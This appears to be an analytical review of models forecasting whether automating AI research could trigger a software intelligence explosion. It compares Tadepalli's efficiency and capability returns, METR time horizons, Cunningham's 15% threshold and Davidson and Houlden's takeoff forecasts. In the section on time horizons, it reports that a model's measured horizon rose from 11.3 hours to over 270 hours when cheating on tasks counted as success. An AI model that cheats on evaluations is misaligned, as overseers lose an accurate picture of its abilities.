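In the CES function, once AI does most tasks, its share of the value of output stays constant if the human share of tasks falls by roughly (1−σ)% for every 1% increase in AI workers per person. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI workers about tenfold each year. To keep AI's share of the value of output constant, the human share of tasks would then have to fall by about 68% a year if σ is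 0.5, and by 80% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the human share fell by 1.7% a year in American business.

Somewhat slower automation could also be enough. The remaining human tasks would then limit output, but that limit would rise as those tasks were automated, and it might rise fast enough for growth to explode anyway. An economy-wide explosion would need faster automation than any in history, but AI research alone could plausibly be automated much faster than the whole economy.

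### Capability and efficiency

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, applies the idea to a lab whose chips and human staff are fixed. It starts from a weakness in the standard equation, which assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Taken literally, the equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

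Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. With a fixed stock of chips, efficiency determines how many AI researchers the lab can run.

The model's formula for research effort shows why a lab needs both. The table gives effort relative to the human staff working alone, assuming that people move to the tasks AI can't do and that σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

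| AI researchers per human researcher | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8 | 20 | 21 |
| 200 | 5.6 | 104 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 5.8 | 248 | about 1,850 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | about 370 | about 134,000 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, a hundred times as many AI researchers raises effort by only about a fifth. If the lab has 20 AI researchers per person, increasing AI's share of the tasks from 90% to 99% raises effort by about 5%, because the same AI researchers have to cover more tasks.

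Both kinds of progress depend on the level of technology, A. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the human share of tasks falls by μ%, which raises the ceiling set by human tasks by μ/(1−σ)%. In the long run, effort grows only as fast as the slower of the two. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both

λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1−σ)β (capability)

The number of AI researchers and the ceiling set by human tasks must both grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research, after allowing for duplicated work. Dividing each condition by its right-hand side gives the efficiency returns, λη/β, and the capability returns, λμ/((1−σ)β), which must both be above 1. The efficiency returns are r, applied to the cost of running models.

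If only efficiency improves fast enough, the remaining human tasks hold research back, as in Baumol's argument. If only capability improves fast enough, a nearly constant number of AI researchers is spread over more and more tasks while ideas get harder to find. Aghion and colleagues' model avoids this second problem because its economy keeps accumulating machines. But it takes the pace of automation as given, whereas in Tadepalli's model better AI speeds up automation, so progress can accelerate even though people always keep some tasks.

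### Estimating the two returns

Nobody can measure A directly, so Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Half the weight for efficiency growth goes to an estimate based on the falling price of open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, this estimate is about 3.2 times a year. Three estimates of training efficiency share the other half, and one of them is only about 9% a year. The combined estimate is about 2.5 times a year. Staff at the leading labs grew about 2.4 times a year after ChatGPT's launch. The logarithms of these two growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 1.07.

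To estimate the capability returns, we need to know how fast the human share of tasks is falling. No public list shows which research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli uses time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes on tasks the model is predicted to complete half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can work by itself. On version 1.1 of METR's task suite, time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023.

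Tadepalli converts horizons into a share of tasks by assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Each task counts in proportion to its length, so a ten-hour task counts as much as ten one-hour tasks. Beyond four hours, the lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work in tasks longer than h hours is proportional to h^(−k). Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon then cuts the remaining human work to 2^(−1.31), or about 40%, of its previous level.

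Some of the growth in horizons comes from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to software. The capability returns are then

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86)

where 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of the horizon on a logarithmic scale and 0.39 is 1−σ. With unrounded inputs this comes to 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore cuts the human share about 2.5-fold and raises the ceiling it sets about 11-fold.

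To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of the draws. The rate of efficiency improvement is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

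Progress can pass the threshold and still speed up slowly. With efficiency returns of 1.07 and λ at 1, efficiency has to double about 15 times, a gain of roughly 40,000-fold, before the long-run pace of progress doubles. The pace could rise much more in the shorter run as AI takes over tasks that currently hold the lab back. Half of the draws give an "explosion," but it could be a fairly gentle one, or software could reach its physical limits first.

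### Is a longer task a harder one?

Tadepalli's method assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, which is only roughly true. METR tested a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

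The tasks are also cleaner than real research, since they need little background knowledge and a program can score the results. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Such gaps would delay automation without necessarily slowing its growth. If the horizon for some kind of research were 100 times shorter but doubled just as often, it would be about two years and five months behind. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which supports using a growth rate measured on software tasks.

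Judgement may not follow the same trend, however. In November 2026, METR published new tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the tests included designing new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In METR's June evaluation (2026), Claude Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no public model previously tested by METR had solved. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success, and METR thought it probably couldn't reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

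High scores don't guarantee useful work in ordinary jobs either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

These horizons have become hard to measure. In January, METR (2026) published a warning from one of the method's main authors that many people overstate its precision. In June, METR (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Under Tadepalli's formula, people would still do about 19% of research work at 11.3 hours and about 0.3% at 270 hours.

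Anthropic's figures provide a rough check on how fast the unautomated share is shrinking. The share of work there that AI didn't lead fell from 99% in March 2026 to 74% in August, a pace that would halve it in a year. Tadepalli's inputs imply a fall of about 92% a year, including the effect of larger training runs. Using Anthropic's rate instead, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 0.96, just under the threshold. Five months is a short period, and AI's share was rising from almost nothing, so the rate could soon be much higher. Staff may also take time to hand over work that AI can already do. Still, this more direct measure of automation gives such a different result that it is harder to be confident that capability returns are well above the threshold.

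### The longest tasks

The estimate of k comes from 96 tasks that people have completed under timed conditions. Only 15 of them took longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, including 31 of eight hours or more, but only five of those 31 have a measured human time. The rest have only estimated times, which Tadepalli leaves out.

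A research project can take months, so the formula extrapolates the curve far beyond the data. METR chose its tasks to test models, and they may not match how researchers divide their time. If real research contains more very long tasks, k is lower and each doubling of the horizon automates less. Fitting the curve to tasks above one hour instead of four gives a k of 0.52, so a doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work.

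Tadepalli also fitted the curve to tasks from real software projects and got a k of 1.87. But METR had asked those developers for tasks of at most two hours, which makes long tasks look rarer than they are. Fitting the curve to GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, gives 1.34, close to the main estimate, though few of its tasks resemble AI research.

The capability condition still holds under some of these changes. The returns are about 1.4 with k at 0.52 and about 1.3 with σ at 0, but they fall to about 0.5 with both changes together.

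A Pareto distribution also implies that AI eventually takes over any given task, however long. Some tasks may stay with people for other reasons, such as a law that requires a person to approve each large training run. If 5% of the work always needs people, progress can't accelerate forever. But with σ at 0.61 and all researchers moved to that 5%, the ceiling on effort is about 2,200 times what the human staff could do alone. A legal requirement might therefore never matter much in practice, but it would matter a great deal if more staff couldn't speed up the approvals.

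### Adding experiment compute

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so its two conditions cover only whether AI can replace human thinking fast enough. A lab that met both could still lack the compute to run enough experiments.

Leaving out experiment compute also affects the estimated returns. Labs' experiment compute grew faster than their staff, so some of the past efficiency gains probably came from running more experiments. Counting both staff and compute, with a weight of two-thirds on compute, raises the growth rate of research inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15. The efficiency returns then fall from 1.07 to 0.80 and the capability returns from 3.45 to about 2.6.

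Counting AI's contribution to research would also lower the estimate. Tadepalli assumes that AI contributed little to research effort during the period studied. If AI had raised effort by 50% over three years, research inputs would have grown at about 1.0 a year instead of 0.86, and the efficiency returns would be about 0.92 even without counting experiment compute.

Another omitted factor could make an explosion more likely. In the model, an AI system with better research taste than any person is only a more efficient worker on the tasks it already does. If better taste also reduced the number of experiments a lab needed, it would ease a bottleneck that the model doesn't include.

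If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between experiment compute and cognitive labour is 1, correcting for a fixed stock of chips cuts the efficiency returns further, from 0.80 to about 0.27. If Davidson is right that better algorithms increase the number of experiments in proportion, the returns stay at 0.80, and efficiency growth would have to be about a quarter faster than Tadepalli's central estimate for progress to accelerate.

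## How much takeoff forecasts depend on these parameters

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasts range from a brief speed-up to a decade of progress within a year. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute most of the disagreement to weak evidence. But forecasters also define an intelligence explosion differently, and some use models that omit an input others consider decisive.

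### Three outcomes

Automating AI research could leave the pace of progress almost unchanged, speed progress up a lot until some input runs short, or set off an acceleration that continues until software nears its physical limits.

The size of the speed-up depends on conditions when automation happens: the share of tasks that AI can do, the weight on experiment compute, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and cognitive labour. With a σ of 0.5 and two-thirds of the weight on compute, research could never go more than 1.5 times as fast as today. Whether a large speed-up continues depends mostly on r, the returns to research effort, and on whether better algorithms let a lab run more useful experiments.

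The next table shows how many times more efficient AI software becomes within a year if algorithmic efficiency now triples every year, λ is 1, and automation immediately raises research effort to its ceiling.

| Ceiling on research effort | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 7 | 17 | 43 |
| 30 | 34 | about 310 | about 7,300 |
| 100 | 111 | about 3,100 | about 660,000 |

With a ceiling of 30 and an r of 1, about three weeks would bring as much progress as a year at the old pace. By the end of the first year, ideas would be so much harder to find that progress would be slightly slower than before automation.

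A 30-fold ceiling on research speedup would still be drastic by historical standards. Neither electricity nor computers lastingly raised growth in American income per person above about 2% a year. The comparison is loose because income growth isn't the same as the speed of research. But companies and governments would have weeks to respond to changes that now take a year.

Unbounded acceleration can take longer to change the world than acceleration with a ceiling. The central estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* just meets the condition for an explosion, but software would have to become about 40,000 times more efficient before the long-run pace of progress doubled. A lab with a ceiling of 30 doesn't meet that condition, yet it could change the world much sooner.

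### What each model asks

| Source | Question | Most important number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu | Can progress keep accelerating on fixed chips? | σ between cognitive labour and experiment compute | Yes if σ is 2.58, no if it is about zero |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Can it keep accelerating if experiments never run short? | Growth in the efficiency of running AI | Yes in 49% of simulations |
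| Cunningham and colleagues | Is the feedback loop strong enough now? | Research effort gained per point on a capabilities index | No: at most 9%, against a threshold of 15% |
| Davidson's note for Forethought | Will effective training compute rise 100,000-fold in a year without new chips? | σ between cognitive labour and experiment compute | 10 to 40% |
| Davidson and Houlden | How many years of AI progress could fit into one? | Initial speed-up from automation | About 60% for more than three, 20% for more than ten |
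| Jaffe and Sherburn, using the AI Futures Model | Can better research taste alone sustain acceleration? | How fast taste improves as models do | 88% of simulations, up from 51% |

The percentages measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The last row and the 49% are shares of simulations, not probabilities. Davidson and Houlden's forecasts also assume that AI can already do all of the research, so they leave out the chance that this never happens.

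### Fixed weights or changing ones

Much of the disagreement fits into a single test. On a fixed stock of chips, with AI doing all the research, progress accelerates as long as

r · [w + s·(1−w)] > 1

Here w is labour's current weight and s, as before, is how many times the supply of useful experiments doubles when algorithmic efficiency doubles.

If s is 1, as Davidson argues, the test becomes r > 1, regardless of w. If s is 0, as in Whitfill and Wu's model, the test becomes r·w > 1.

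The simplest way to add compute to Charles Jones's equation is to give each input a constant weight. With chips fixed, everything that depends on A then collapses into a single power:

dA/dt = c · A^(1+g), where g = λ·[w + s·(1−w)] − β

and c is a constant. If g is positive on the day AI takes over the research, it stays positive, and progress accelerates without end.

The CES function describes only how inputs combine at a given moment, so a low σ doesn't by itself show whether accumulated discoveries will make the same chips more productive later. But a modeller can replace the constant weights in Jones's equation with the CES function. If σ is below 1, w then falls whenever cognitive labour grows faster than the supply of experiments, and g falls with it.

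For example, suppose λ is 1, r is 2, s is 0.25 and the two inputs start with equal weights. The left side of the test is 1.25, so progress accelerates at first. With constant weights, it accelerates forever. With a σ of 0.83, acceleration stops after efficiency has risen about 100-fold, when the pace is a third faster than at the start. With a σ of 0.71, it stops after a tenfold gain, when the pace is 15% faster. Even perfect measurements of r, w and s on the first day would be the same in all three cases.

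The form of the equation also affects whether A becomes infinite in finite time or keeps growing but stays finite. In the constant-weight version, any positive g makes A infinite in finite time. Ord shows that this comes from treating improvement as continuous. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If each round of improvement instead takes a full unit of time and adds A² at the end, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, which is faster than any exponential but never infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, and treats the singularity as a sign that the equation must stop fitting the system before then.

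### Why σ decides one model and hardly matters in another

Whitfill and Wu's σ measures substitution between cognitive labour and a stock of chips that software can't enlarge. Their estimates fall on both sides of 1, the threshold in their model, so learning the true value would nearly settle their question.

Tadepalli's σ describes substitution between research tasks, and therefore between human researchers and the AI systems that do some of those tasks. From his simulations, he calculated how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear, on average, if one input were known exactly:

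| Input | Share of uncertainty it would remove |
|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 11% |
| How common very long research tasks are | 2% |
| σ between research tasks | 2% |
| Software's share of growth in time horizons | 1% |
| Growth in time horizons | 0% |

Learning the value of every input except efficiency growth would remove 24% of the uncertainty. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

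σ matters so little because it enters only one of his two conditions, and that condition has room to spare. With the other inputs at their central values, the capability returns are about 1.3 when σ is 0 and about 8 when it is 0.83, the two ends of his range. Both are above the threshold of 1. The efficiency returns don't contain σ at all, and at 1.07 they sit almost exactly on the threshold. A fall of 6% would bring them down to it.

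The 2% doesn't mean that bottlenecks are unimportant, because the ranking covers only the uncertainties that Tadepalli put into the model. Experiment compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, isn't among them. He also notes that nobody has estimated his σ. Its range comes mainly from models of the whole economy.

In Tadepalli's simulations, the efficiency returns are above 1 in 56% of draws. If the model included a fixed amount of experiment compute, and σ between experiments and cognitive labour were 1, those returns would have to be multiplied by labour's weight. By a rough calculation, they would then be above 1 in about 7% of draws with equal weights, and in under 1% with two-thirds of the weight on compute. If σ were below 1, no draws would stay above 1 in the long run, and if it were above 1, the figure would remain 56%. Unless better algorithms supply enough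 extra experiments, σ, which Tadepalli leaves out, would therefore matter at least as much as efficiency growth, which he ranks first.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid this problem by measuring the strength of the whole loop as it is now. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and progress in AI capabilities accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

1. the returns to research effort, r
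2. the proportional rise in research effort from a small gain in capabilities
3. the gain in capabilities from a small proportional rise in algorithmic efficiency

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute, they find that the index rises about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute, so doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds about 4.5 points.

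With r set at 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes a doubling of research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, the 4.5 points therefore have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point by taking the fourfold rise in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported and spreading it over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies couldn't yet show that AI helped engineers at all.

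The fourfold figure is the weakest input. It describes what staff believe about their own output, and labour is only part of research. If labour and compute have equal weights and σ is 1, quadrupling staff productivity only doubles research effort, and the gain falls to about 4% per point. METR's estimate that AI had made Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast by October would give about 3% per point over the same 16 points.

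Spending offers another check. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one index point is worth as much to a lab as 15 to 30% more inference compute for its AI researchers. Under their assumptions, research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. Even at 30%, a lab would have to spend more than half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. A 9% gain would require a share of 30 to 60%. No lab has published its share, but 9% seems too high unless spending understates what AI adds when it takes over new tasks.

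Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent acceleration. Suppose AI had made staff only 10% more productive after the first eight points. The next eight would then have raised productivity from 1.1 times to four times, or about 16% per point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But with equal weights on labour and compute, the same 16% gain would raise research effort by only about 8% per point.

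The other inputs tend to make the threshold too low. The value of 6.5 comes from extra compute, and many past algorithms helped mainly because training runs were growing. If better algorithms raise the index only half as much when compute is fixed, the threshold doubles to about 31%. The assumed growth in research effort, threefold a year, also leaves out the recent surge in compute for AI coding. Including it would lower r and raise the threshold further, unless algorithmic progress has sped up too.

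Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee lasting acceleration either. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which happen when AI improves only some of the algorithms a model needs. If two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI keeps improving only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. The test result could be above 1 during the spurt and then fall below 1.

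### How the size of the first jump drives a forecast

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when AI can do all AI research. They define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They draw four numbers at random:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r, after allowing for fixed compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
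| Years of AI progress left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| How much the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In 57% of simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten did. These results are meant to be read to only one significant figure, or about 60% and 20%. A year of progress here includes the usual gains from both software and compute. Software supplied about half of those gains, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before, on average over the year, and fitting in ten years requires it to improve 20 times as fast.

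The range assumed for the initial speed-up is nearly enough to produce the first forecast. An initial speed-up drawn from this range exceeds 6 about 60% of the time and 20 about 17% of the time. Progress then speeds up in some simulations and slows down in others, and these effects seem to roughly cancel out over one year. The forecast is therefore mainly a judgement about how much abundant AI labour would help on the first day.

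Five surveyed researchers estimated that this help would speed up AI progress as a whole by 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5, which corresponds to 10 times for software. A simple formula with σ at 1 and equal weights gives 15 times. For the same increase in labour, the CES function gives about 7.5 times when σ is 0.83 and 4.3 times when σ is 0.71. Davidson and Houlden's median of 8 is therefore close to what a mild compute bottleneck implies, although their equation for the period after the first jump sets σ at 1.

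That later assumption matters much more for the larger forecast. With a fixed ceiling of 30 on research effort, λ at 1 and efficiency now tripling each year, making three years of progress in one year would take an r of about 2.5. Making ten years of progress in one year would take an r of nearly 30, far above any published estimate. A ceiling of 5.7 rules out even three years of progress in one, because software would have to improve six times as fast as it does now.

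Their median r of 1.2 is also less secure than it looks. They reached it by adjusting an estimate for computer vision several times:

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger clusters for which to invent new algorithms | 1.7 |
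| Earlier AI uses up some of the easy improvements | 1.2 |

The fourth step lowers r by a quarter. Davidson and Houlden don't cut it further partly because the number of near-frontier experiments hasn't grown in recent years. If the number of useful experiments had grown as fast as staff in the past, the equal weights in their equation would imply halving r, and the final figure would be about 0.8. If they had instead not doubled r for greater capability, the final figure would be about 0.6. Either change alone would turn the median case from acceleration into a slowdown.

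Some evidence suggests a weaker bottleneck. *AI 2027* asked AI researchers how much more slowly they would work with a tenth of the compute, and the answer was about 40%. With σ at 1, this implies a weight on compute of about 0.22, well below both one-half and the two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill infer from spending. r would then need to be only about 1.3. But a researcher who loses chips can still learn from colleagues who have them, so the answer may not apply to a whole lab.

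Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of fitting ten years into one rose to 32%. That version also started with a higher r and put software further from its limits. They call the distance to those limits a massive uncertainty, since they estimated it by comparing AI training with human learning and then guessing how far human learning could improve.

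Davidson earlier put the chance of a much larger gain, 100,000-fold in a year, at 10 to 40%. With experiments fixed and algorithmic efficiency now tripling each year, a lab would need a ceiling of about 60 to reach that gain, even if r were 4. With equal weights, that requires a σ above about 0.86. If efficiency already improves tenfold a year, the highest current estimate, a ceiling of about 30 would be enough. The upper half of Davidson's range seems hard to justify unless σ is very close to 1 or better algorithms keep increasing the number of experiments a lab can run, both of which he thinks are plausible.

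### Adding research taste

The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, includes a separate route to acceleration. More capable models have better research taste, so each experiment yields more progress, which leads to still more capable models. A "taste-only singularity" happens if this loop alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their results from TasteVal, the benchmark of research taste, into this model. They used parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project chose in August 2026, which assume that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On TasteVal, taste has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025.

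With that one change, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of it arriving before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%.

The new value is much less certain than these shifts suggest. Its 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes the old value of 8. Before December 2025, the same benchmark gave one doubling every 15.7 points. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The results depend on the assumptions that the recent trend continues, that it holds in large labs as well as on a single chip, and that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast.

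The same figures give a rough value for s. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 index points. On the faster trend, taste doubles every 4.6 points, so each doubling of efficiency would nearly double what a lab learns from a fixed amount of experiment compute, and s would be about 0.98. If taste instead doubled every 8 points, s would be about 0.56. If σ is below 1, r would then have to be above about 1.8 for progress to keep accelerating, compared with just over 1 on the faster trend.

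Jaffe and Sherburn also apply their estimate to the 15% threshold. Taste that doubles every 4.6 points makes experiment compute about 15% more productive per point, which is almost exactly the threshold for the loop to sustain itself. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the loop sustains itself over most of the plausible range for what an index point is worth in inference compute. If a third of the money still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.
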